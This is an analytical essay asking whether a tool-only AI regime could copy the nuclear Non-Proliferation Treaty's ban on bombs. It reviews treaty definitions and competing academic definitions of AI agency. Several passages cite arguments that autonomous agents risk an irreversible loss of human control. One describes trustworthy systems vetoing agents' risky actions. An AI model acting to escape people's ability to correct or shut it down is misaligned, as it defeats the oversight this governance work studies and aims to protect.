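# Is agency to AI what the bomb is to nuclear technology? What a tool-only rule should forbid

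## The nuclear bargain and the proposals to allow AI only as a tool

A tool-only regime for artificial intelligence (AI) would permit systems that work under human direction and forbid some class of autonomous systems, or agents. An agent pursues goals by choosing actions and carrying them out, while a tool returns an answer and leaves a person to act. The regime would treat agency, the degree to which a system behaves like an agent, as nuclear law treats the bomb. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states may run reactors but may not build bombs. Proponents hope a similar treaty could forbid the dangerous form of AI while letting everyone keep the rest.

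### What states gave up and what they kept

Governments signed the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968. The text published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and most of the bargain concerns what those states promise and receive.

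Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, accept them from anyone or seek help in building them. In exchange, they keep an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. All parties agree to share equipment, materials and know-how for those purposes as fully as possible. The five weapon states promise not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others get them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

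The bargain depends on inspection. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, cover all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear work. Exporters may sell such material, or equipment designed to process it, only where safeguards apply. The treaty also requires inspectors to avoid hampering economic development, so the right to reactors limits what inspectors may do as well as rewarding states for giving up the bomb.

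Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that a bomb requires special materials, such as plutonium or uranium enriched above 90 per cent, and that these give off measurable signatures, so a routine inspection can expose a secret programme from the tiniest trace. They rate the IAEA's record as extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, but add that the agency could not reverse North Korea's programme after discovering it.

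The bargain has always allowed a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The parties nonetheless decided in 1995 to keep the treaty in force indefinitely. It is now under visible strain. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions. Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, had warned beforehand of lost credibility and afterwards called the failure "disastrous for this regime".

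Delegates still affirmed their support for the treaty's main aims. The sticking point was a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, the occupied Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine in 2022, and Iran in 2026. These disputes were about compliance, war and fairness, not about the definition of a bomb. A treaty against AI agents would face all the same political disputes, and its parties would first have to agree on what an agent is.

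### From Google Maps to Scientist AI

The distinction between tools and agents entered the debate about AI risk in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI. One of his objections, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was that the institute had neglected a kind of AI that does not pursue anything. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no quantity of its own that it tries to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

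Karnofsky also gave step-by-step definitions of tools and agents, which the discussion post *Tools versus agents* quotes. Both kinds of system first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises for its user what A is, what it would probably bring about along the way and which other actions would also score well, whereas an agent executes A. Suppose someone asks for a plan to prevent human suffering, and the calculation turns up both "cure all diseases" and "kill all humans". A person who reads the list can reject the second plan, but an agent that ranks it first will carry it out.

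On these definitions, a tool and an agent differ only in the last step. This makes the idea easy to grasp, but it also means that a tool becomes an agent as soon as someone connects its output to something that can act. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, traces Karnofsky's idea back to conversations in 2011 and raises the separate difficulty that people can still misuse a tool that is perfectly safe in itself.

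Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, widened the idea from single programs to the whole of AI development. Drexler (2019) observed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of superintelligence had usually imagined one mind-like agent with a goal. He proposed thinking instead of "comprehensive AI services", a growing stock of systems that each perform tasks and that together can do anything a general intelligence could. People could still build agents, but these would be "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in the reference entry *Comprehensive AI services*), and progress would not depend on them. Drexler was describing a path that AI might take, and Karnofsky a possibility that others had overlooked. Neither was drafting a prohibition, but a prohibition would need Drexler's claim that agents are optional, because if that is true, a society can decline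 to make them and lose little else.

The nuclear comparison entered a policy proposal in March 2025, when Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people. Aguirre (2025) asks governments to set lines that nobody crosses, "as we have for nuclear technologies" and for weapons of mass destruction. He likens large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, costly and hard to produce, and he expects long-term limits on AI to rest on agreements among states, as limits on nuclear proliferation do. The counterpart of the reactor is what he calls Tool AI, meaning AI that stays under human control. The chapter *Engineering the future* argues that such tools, built in place of autonomous superhuman systems, can deliver "(almost)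 everything humanity wants".

A month earlier, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors had proposed Scientist AI, a technical design for a powerful system without agency, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It combines a world model, which produces theories to explain what it observes, with an inference machine, which answers questions by working out how probable each answer is under those theories. The system is trained to produce good explanations, whereas agents are usually rewarded for succeeding at a task in the world. A forecast can influence events, as when a predicted election result sways voters. To prevent this, the system can answer for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. Bengio and colleagues want to use it to speed up science, to check the actions that AI agents propose, and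 to help with the research needed to build still more capable AI safely.

### The analogy as an argument

Put together, the nuclear bargain and the preference for tools yield a short argument:

1. One form of a technology carries its catastrophic hazard.
2. In AI, that form is the autonomous agent.
3. A rule that forbids autonomous agents leaves most of the benefits of AI intact.

Governments should therefore forbid autonomous agents and leave AI tools legal. Agents would be the prohibited form, meaning the version of a technology that a rule forbids while allowing others.

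For nuclear technology, the first premise is close to true. A reactor can melt down and poison a region, but only explosive devices can cause the devastation of nuclear war that opens the preamble of the NPT. The claim that agents have the same position in AI is much stronger than anything most advocates of tools have committed to. "Agency is the bomb" is a simplification, and Aguirre and Bengio each depart from it.

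Aguirre wants to prevent the building of systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence. He would treat systems that lack one of the three more lightly. A self-driving car is autonomous but would remain legal under the rules that already govern cars. A personal assistant of modest ability would also remain legal, though it is both general and autonomous. He suggests that an expert virology system, however, should probably face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. He writes that a tool is not safe merely because it is a tool, and he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The tiger better resembles the systems he would forbid, because it can be dangerous without anyone using it.

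Bengio and colleagues come closer to equating agency with the bomb. They say "unchecked AI agency" creates risks ranging from misuse by malicious people to an irreversible loss of human control, and that understanding the world is intrinsically safer than acting in it. But they think rogue AI arises from agency combined with superhuman capability. They also list ways to make an agent less dangerous without abolishing it: limiting its knowledge to one field, restricting what it can do, reducing how far ahead it can plan, or having a trustworthy system veto its riskier actions, which assumes that agents exist. They argue on precautionary grounds for investing in a different kind of AI, but their paper contains no treaty text banning the kind that companies now build.

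Both agree with the simple argument that agency contributes decisively to the worst outcomes, but they treat it as one factor among several, dangerous in combination with the others and in large amounts. The simple argument is still worth examining because it would lead to a ban with a single condition, which is easier to write and explain than a ban with several.

The claim about benefits has more explicit support. Aguirre argues that some of the most capable AI systems are already narrow ones, built for speech, images, games or scientific prediction, and that human experts with such tools could do most of what people hope to get from autonomous superhuman AI. Physics, he says, already has physicists, who need better instruments. He concedes that cures for many diseases would take longer, but argues that humanity can wait and still get the benefits of more powerful systems once someone can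 guarantee their safety, while a disaster caused by haste could not be undone. Bengio and colleagues argue more narrowly that forming hypotheses and designing experiments requires good probability estimates but not human-like pursuit of goals. Both arguments are forecasts about what tools could achieve, and neither shows how much of AI's value lies in having a system do the work rather than advise on it.

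Aguirre is also less confident than his slogan suggests about the hazards that would remain if AI were only a tool. Asked whether society can manage them, he answers with "a clear...maybe". Today a person who wants a chemical weapon has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly criminal. A capable and obedient tool could replace the team, and if its developer releases it for anyone to modify, users can probably remove the safeguards. So even in a world without dangerous agents, he would restrict what developers may release to the public, much as details of nuclear and explosive technology are restricted.

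### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

Most published criticism of the nuclear analogy does not address the difference between tools and agents. It is directed at the idea of an "IAEA for AI", which the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both held up as a model. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) gives the fullest version of this criticism, based on three differences between AI and nuclear technology.

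Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in every sector, while the most important use of splitting the atom has been the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. The nuclear regime, in their view, works like an export cartel, which needs to control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere, and AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. Even an old, crude bomb transforms a state's strategic position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They would rather govern AI through bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

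The fact that AI is general-purpose is only a weak objection to a tool-only regime. Advocates of the regime agree that AI is useful almost everywhere, which is why they want to forbid one form of it and keep the others. The objection would be decisive against a ban on all AI, but hardly anyone proposes one.

Scarcity is a harder problem. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for AI's equivalent of uranium, and a handful of firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate their production. Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers have moved restricted Nvidia chips into China in large numbers, that competitors will catch up, and that better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware. Aguirre thinks chips could be easier to control than uranium, because manufacturers can build in locks that report a chip's location or stop it working without a renewed licence. But he concedes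 that cheaper hardware and better algorithms will weaken any cap on computing power. If he is right about the locks, a regulator could limit how much computing anyone uses, and so influence how capable AI systems become. It would have little control over whether those systems act autonomously, because the same chips can run a route planner or an autonomous agent.

The contrast between binary and continuous value challenges the first premise of the argument. If danger grows smoothly with performance, it isn't confined to any single form of AI, and any line will look arbitrary to the people just on the wrong side. Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception, a breakthrough to superintelligence, which might have a binary effect by giving its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Aguirre's firmest prohibition covers this same case. They disagree less than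 their titles suggest, and much of their disagreement is about whether superintelligence is a real enough prospect to write rules for.

Another defence of nuclear comparisons is that they can be useful even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past and found that many do not depend on such a resemblance. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states more precisely. Others draw warnings from cases such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have placed atomic energy under international control and failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Still others cite the boldness of such early plans so that equally bold proposals will be considered today. Hatz also considers it useful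 to learn from the comparison that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

This is a good answer to people who would drop the subject, but it does little to support the tool-only argument. That argument copies the NPT's central device, which is to prohibit one form of a technology while permitting other uses, rather than drawing on the treaty for vocabulary or cautionary tales. Hatz grants that transferring a policy directly requires a close similarity, which the other functions she describes do not. One study in her review, which draws on the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, suggests where that similarity would have to lie. It concludes that no one can verify a limit on AI systems unless the permitted and restricted ones are technically distinguishable.

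By September 2026 the nuclear comparison had "won out" over dozens of other analogies, as the nuclear-policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons judged it, and had spread through government rhetoric as well as research. An American congressional commission had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and the US energy secretary had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode from October, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before states attempt international frameworks.

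Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds some truth in the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model, with great consequences. But in her view, a nuclear weapon kills directly, while a released model does harm later, when people use it for biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or market manipulation. This is misuse, harm that people do on purpose with an AI system's help. Aguirre and Bengio worry about misuse too, but their case against autonomous systems rests mainly on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. A ban on agents addresses loss of control directly, but it prevents the harms Gibbons lists only where people could not have caused them with a tool.

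## How arms-control treaties define what they forbid

A law against AI agents would have to define them, just as arms-control treaties had to define bombs, germs and poisons. Nuclear treaties forbid an object or an event, whatever its purpose. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons forbid materials according to the use their owners intend. This difference follows from facts about the technologies, and those facts make it possible to judge in advance whether a ban on something would work regardless of its purpose.

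### The undefined bomb

The ban in the first two articles of the NPT, as published by UNODA, covers "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The treaty defines neither term, although it uses both again to distinguish countries that have the bomb from those that don't.

The negotiators knew that the treaty did not define "nuclear weapons." Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, describes an American draft of March 1966 that left a blank after the term. The United States said that the treaty needed a definition but that technical experts could supply one later. The experts never did, and in 1968 delegates were still unsure what the term covered. American officials told Congress that it meant bombs and warheads, but not the missiles that carry them or the reactor that drives a nuclear submarine. Shaker, who had been an Egyptian delegate at the talks, cites the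 political explanation that a definition might have drawn attention to how much the Soviet Union had conceded over America's nuclear arrangements with its NATO allies.

The *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (1967), which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, does define them. Article 5 describes a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy "in an uncontrolled manner" and whose characteristics make it suitable for war. A rocket or aircraft that carries the device is not part of the weapon if it is separable from the device. The word "uncontrolled" excludes reactors, because their operators control the rate at which they release energy.

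Shaker compares the Latin American definition with the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under which a device is an atomic weapon if its principal purpose is to serve as a weapon or to help develop one. The Latin American definition depends on physical characteristics instead of purpose, so it would cover a nuclear charge for digging a canal if an army could also use it. The American definition would not cover that charge.

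### Peaceful nuclear explosions

A peaceful nuclear explosion is one set off for a civil purpose, such as digging a canal or freeing natural gas from rock. In the 1960s several governments expected such explosions to be useful, so the negotiators had to decide whether a state could renounce the bomb and still build nuclear explosives for such purposes. In August 1966 the United States argued against allowing this, because any state able to detonate a peaceful device could also detonate a weapon. A year later, identical American and Soviet drafts included the words "other nuclear explosive devices". Shaker reads the negotiating record as showing that these words meant devices for peaceful purposes.

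Most governments accepted the technical point, which experts advising the UN Secretary-General had confirmed. "We find difficulty in knowing where to draw the line," a Malaysian delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee. The drafters therefore stopped trying to separate peaceful explosives from weapons and extended the prohibition to everything that produces a nuclear explosion. Japan and Italy accepted this on the understanding that the ban on peaceful devices would lapse if engineers ever developed one that differed from a weapon. Shaker doubts that anyone could invent a nuclear explosive that would be useless in war.

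Brazil and India objected. Brazil declared in 1967 that it did not intend to acquire nuclear weapons but would not give up the right to make explosives for "great engineering work". An Indian delegate said that Switzerland makes no cars but would not want to give up the right to make them. Brazil also argued that a ban on explosions would not stop proliferation, because a state could build a bomb without testing it. A state with a peaceful explosive, it said, would still have to take several steps before it had a weapon. It added that nobody asks peaceful countries to stop making conventional explosives for industry.

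The comparison with conventional explosives is the best of these arguments, because governments allow quarries to use dynamite even though it would work just as well for a saboteur. A regulator can tolerate an imperfect boundary when the harm from each mistake is small. A diverted load of dynamite might destroy a building, while a single diverted nuclear device might destroy the centre of a city.

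The same dispute arose over the Treaty of Tlatelolco, even though it defines a nuclear weapon and both Brazil and Mexico had signed it. Article 18 allows peaceful nuclear explosions, even with devices similar to those in weapons, provided that states respect the other articles, including Article 5. Brazil read this as permission to build its own nuclear explosives. Alfonso García Robles, the Mexican diplomat who had led the work on the treaty, replied that a state would first have to prove that the explosion did not require a nuclear weapon as Article 5 defines one. Experts agreed that this was impossible, so on his reading the treaty allowed no such explosions until the technology changed.

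Article V of the NPT compensates members without nuclear weapons by letting them share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions under international observation, at a charge that is as low as possible and excludes research and development costs. Under principles the United States proposed in March 1967, the nuclear powers would have kept control of the devices, so a country could have a canal dug without holding a bomb. Timerbaev (1999), a former Soviet diplomat who took part in some of the talks, reports in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that no state ever officially asked for the service.

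India stayed outside the treaty, and on 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device underground. Schneider, the American embassy's deputy chief of mission, reported that the Indian foreign secretary had telephoned him with the news and said that India was absolutely opposed to military uses and saw large possibilities in mining. In another cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), Schneider recalled that the United States had agreed in 1956 to supply heavy water for India's CIRUS reactor on the condition that India use it for peaceful purposes. India could maintain that it had kept this promise, because it called the explosion peaceful.

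Few outsiders accepted the description. *The Peaceful Explosion* gives the official yield as 12 kilotons and the likelier figure as about 8. It also notes that the device was not a deliverable weapon, which supports Brazil's point about further steps. Canada still cut off nearly all nuclear assistance to India. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, India was censured despite the peaceful label and lost much of the foreign help its civil programme had depended on. The NSC Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior US officials, feared a "chain reaction" in which perhaps ten more states would acquire some weapons capability or conduct "peaceful" explosions.

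The treaty survived the test. O'Mahoney (2020) finds that the test spurred the treaty's supporters in the United States and Canada into action, and that several notable holdouts ratified within two years. These included Italy and Japan, which had once wanted the ban on peaceful devices to be conditional.

The NPT still left the five weapon states free to conduct peaceful explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would end that freedom. Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), obliges every party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The prohibition covers an event, so nobody has to examine the device or ask who set it off and why. A party could not excuse a test by calling it peaceful, as India did in 1974.

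### Where making a bomb begins

Even the nuclear prohibition has no clear starting point. The NPT forbids most states to "manufacture" a nuclear explosive device, and manufacture is a long process. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate, called it a ladder with many rungs and asked on which rung the ban should start. She said a ban on only the final act would come late, but investigating politicians' early thinking and scientists' laboratory work would be difficult, and governments would resent it. She hoped the ban could start somewhere in the middle.

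The negotiators never agreed on a definition of "manufacture". As Shaker records, a Soviet draft of 1965 would have forbidden states even to prepare for manufacture, but the final text does not mention preparation. In 1967 Switzerland told the American and Soviet co-chairmen that it considered uranium enrichment and plutonium extraction legal for civil purposes. The United States said that it could not yet formulate a comprehensive definition, but gave examples. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would producing components usable only in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme would not count if done under safeguards.

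None of these examples settles the case of a state that has only made calculations and drawings. William Foster, the American official who supplied them, added that facts about the purpose of an activity would help to show whether it broke the rule. The drafters had kept intention out of the definition of a nuclear explosive, but Foster's answer made it relevant to whether a state is making one. How to judge that is still unsettled. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2017) observes that the NPT does not specify what evidence would show that a state is seeking the bomb. By then its researchers had spent six years on a "nuclear firewall", a set of indicators covering materials, equipment, activities and context that would distinguish weapons work from peaceful work.

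The test-ban treaty does not define "nuclear explosion" either. Goldblat (1997) describes a controversy among its negotiators over hydronuclear experiments, which release small amounts of nuclear energy. The Arms Control Association holds that the ban covers all nuclear explosions, in line with President Clinton's "zero yield" proposal of 1995. The Association relies on the negotiating record because the treaty article gives no figure for yield.

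Much weapons work falls outside the ban. An American analysis of the article, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists activities that do not count as a nuclear explosion, including computer modelling, experiments that use laboratory pulses to fuse tiny quantities of fuel, and subcritical tests, in which fissile material never sustains a chain reaction. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) confirms that weapons research and development remain legal as long as no test has a nuclear yield. A weapon state can therefore keep improving its designs. The treaty's drafters hoped to slow that work by denying designers the final proof that a new bomb explodes.

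### Definition by purpose

This kind of prohibition would not work for germs and poisons. Vaccine makers grow dangerous microbes and chemical plants ship poisons by the tonne, so banning the materials themselves would close whole industries. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons instead use the general purpose criterion, which forbids materials based on their intended purpose, type and quantity, and does not depend on a list of names.

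The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Its first article, reproduced in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or keep microbes, other biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a state would struggle to justify a large fermenter full of it. The article's second paragraph, which the National Academies also print, forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

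Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, the organisation responsible for carrying out the treaty, is more detailed. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. All such chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, count as chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Shells and other devices designed specifically to cause harm by releasing such chemicals also count as chemical weapons.

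Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Suppose a town's waterworks needs ten tonnes a year and keeps ten tonnes in cylinders. Under the convention, the chlorine is a toxic chemical but not a chemical weapon, because its purpose is legal and the amount fits that purpose. If an army seizes the cylinders to release the gas over enemy trenches, the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon. The exemption also fails if the waterworks stores a thousand tonnes, even if its manager says it is all for drinking water, because a century's supply is not consistent with that purpose. An inspector can conclude this without the manager admitting to any other purpose.

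The rule on quantities lets inspectors judge intentions partly by measuring tonnes of chemicals. Quantity cannot settle the question alone, because the same canister of tear gas can be legal for police to use on rioters but illegal for an army to use as a method of warfare. Quantity is also a weaker guide for microbes than for chemicals, because a small culture can grow into a large one.

Fixed lists and thresholds also help inspectors of chemical plants. An annex to the convention lists the chemicals subject to routine verification, though an unlisted poison is still forbidden as a weapon. The convention also covers plants for making any unlisted chemical that could be used in weapons and for which a country has no legal use above one tonne a year. It exempts plants that can make less than a tonne of such a chemical. It also exempts plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product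 of legal work, if it makes up no more than 3 per cent of the total product and the plant is open to inspection.

Unlike a list, a definition by purpose already covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. But inspectors can seldom apply it to an object in isolation. An inspector who finds chlorine can't tell whether it is forbidden until he knows who owns it, how much there is and what it is for. A rule for AI based on purpose would have the same problem.

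### Four tests for a prohibited form

Drafters could ban nuclear explosives outright, and they could not ban chlorine. Four questions bring out why, and they apply to any technology of which someone proposes to forbid one form:

1. Boundary: can an inspector tell what falls under the prohibition?
2. Coverage: does the catastrophic harm require the prohibited form?
3. Cost: can people give up its harmless instances cheaply?
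4. Distance: does a slow or expensive step separate it from what remains legal?

Chlorine easily passes the first of these, since any chemist can identify it. It fails the other three because attackers can use many other poisons instead, cities need chlorine to treat their water, and a full cylinder needs little more work to become a weapon.

A finished nuclear explosive passes the boundary test as well. Governments could tell that India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 without establishing what India intended. The doubtful cases concern Myrdal's lower rungs and experiments with tiny yields. But the boundary is clear only because the negotiators drew it around all nuclear explosives. If they had forbidden only nuclear weapons, any state could have built a bomb and claimed it was for digging canals.

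A ban on nuclear explosive devices does even better on coverage, because a world without them would be safe from nuclear war no matter what accidents its reactors had. The main gap in the NPT is that five countries may keep their arsenals. A better definition of the bomb would not close that gap, because the problem is who has to obey the rule.

States gave up little by forgoing peaceful nuclear explosions, though nobody could be sure of this in 1968. Timerbaev recounts that the United States first tested a peaceful explosion in 1957 and closed its programme in 1973 because of the environmental damage and poor economic prospects. The Soviet Union continued until 1988 and set off 124 explosions, some to put out runaway gas wells and others to hollow out storage chambers in salt. It also planned to use explosions to redirect northern rivers, but abandoned the idea because radiation would have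 crossed its borders in breach of the partial test ban of 1963. The explosions had some uses, but ordinary engineering could do without them. Brazil, which had vehemently defended them, told the other NPT parties in a United Nations (2015) document that its laws now prohibit the manufacture or acquisition of any nuclear explosive device.

The bomb's result is most mixed on the test of distance. A country that runs power stations on imported fuel is far from a weapon, because it would first have to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Yet the treaty does not forbid the plants that produce these materials. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) points out that the treaty's negotiators left the "inalienable" right to peaceful nuclear energy largely undefined as it applies to producing nuclear explosive fuels. A state with its own enrichment plant can legally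 get much of the way to a weapon.

India had shown how short the remaining path to a bomb could be. According to Schneider's cable, Canada's nuclear regulator had concluded in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for the core of a first device and pass off the loss as scrap or processing waste. For states that stop just short of a weapon, Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* advises intelligence agencies to establish the exact status of each piece a bomb would need and to work out what the government intends. The nuclear device therefore passes the distance test only while a state cannot make the material or while inspectors can account for what it makes. This is why safeguards track uranium and plutonium from plant to plant before any bomb exists.

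## What agency is, and whether it has a boundary

Inspectors enforcing a treaty against AI agents would be looking for something that researchers define in many different ways. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) collects the attributes that 21 scholarly works give to agents. Even where these works agree, they often use different terms. For example, one author's "temporal coherence" means much the same as other authors' long-term memory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, which includes a burglar alarm. A 2023 definition excludes the alarm because it requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour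 in advance.

This matters because four of the more developed definitions pick out different dangerous systems. That is a problem for the boundary test, which requires that an inspector be able to tell what the rule prohibits. The distance test requires a slow or expensive step between the forbidden form and the legal ones, and whether there is one depends on how engineers turn a tool into an agent.

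### Four definitions

Recent writers mostly treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe it as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, which AI systems exercise to some extent. Bengio and colleagues break that capacity into three "pillars":

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has none, because they cannot move.
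- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A program that sorts photographs by giving the most accurate probabilities it can has no such preference. If its designers make one kind of photograph count double, it has one.
- Intelligence is knowledge, together with the ability to learn and to reason from it.

On this account, a system is agentic if it has all three. Each comes in degrees, and the definition includes no threshold for how much of each a system needs.

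In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One is to use physics. Another is to assume that the thing will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. When neither is practical, an observer can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. The observer treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if this method yields many reliable predictions about a thing, the thing really does have beliefs and desires. His subject was belief, but AI researchers have adopted the stance as a definition of agents.

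Dennett rules out the lectern in front of him. We could treat it as a rational being that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. But the story adds nothing, because everybody already knew that the lectern would stay put. Dennett says an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact. Inspectors could therefore, in principle, compare their predictions and agree. The difficulty is that the stance also works a little on clams, apple trees and lightning.

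Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wanted a definition of agency that an experiment could check. *Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Its example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and lets the mouse learn this, the odds reverse and the mouse starts choosing left, which shows that it had been going right because of the cheese. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent,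 because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, describe an agent as acting "as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction". Formal definitions that share this idea can still differ on whether a system's history matters. Kenton and colleagues take into account how a system came to exist. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) requires only that someone can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs and choices in a decision problem with partly hidden facts, regardless of the machine's history. Under that definition, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing the world.

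Other researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Underspecification means that the system can reach a goal without being told how, and directness of impact means that it affects the world with no human in between. A search engine leaves its user to choose queries, read papers and compile notes, whereas a more agentic system would take the topic and return a finished literature review.

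Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use four dimensions, but they grade each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. The other two are how complex a system's goals can be and how general its skills are. The two groups of researchers disagree about autonomy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider a core property of agents. Chan and colleagues observe that many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. They call these robots autonomous but deny that they have agency.

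### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six systems, including several that the sources don't use as examples. A "text predictor" is a language model trained only to continue text. The next row covers the same model after developers have tuned it with people's ratings of its answers, as they do for chatbots.

| System | Three pillars | Intentional stance | Causal test | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
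| Thermostat | Barely: one switch, one preferred temperature, almost no intelligence | Yes, in the most minimal way | Not alone, but yes together with its designers | Acts directly, on one simple task |
| Chess program | Yes, within the game | Yes | Depends on how it chooses moves | Acts alone, in a closed world |
| Text predictor | No goal of its own | Works for whichever character it is writing | Unclear | General, but acts only through readers |
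| The same model tuned on human feedback | Gains a goal, still has few affordances | Yes | Unclear, leaning to yes | Much the same, with more complex goals |
| Planner whose plan a person follows | Acts through the person | Yes | Yes, if it revises the plan when consequences change | Less direct, but not harmless |
| Coding agent | High on all three | Yes | Yes, if it responds to the results of its commands | High on most dimensions |

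Dennett treats the thermostat as an extremely simple case of a system with beliefs. It can "believe" that the room is too cold, but the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train just as well, so its beliefs are hardly about rooms. He then imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear for complaints and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. Later it chooses the boiler fuel and buys from the cheapest reliable dealer. By the end it has real beliefs about heat and about this room, but no single addition made the difference. A legislator who wanted to forbid the final device and permit the original would have to choose one of these improvements as the dividing line and defend that choice.

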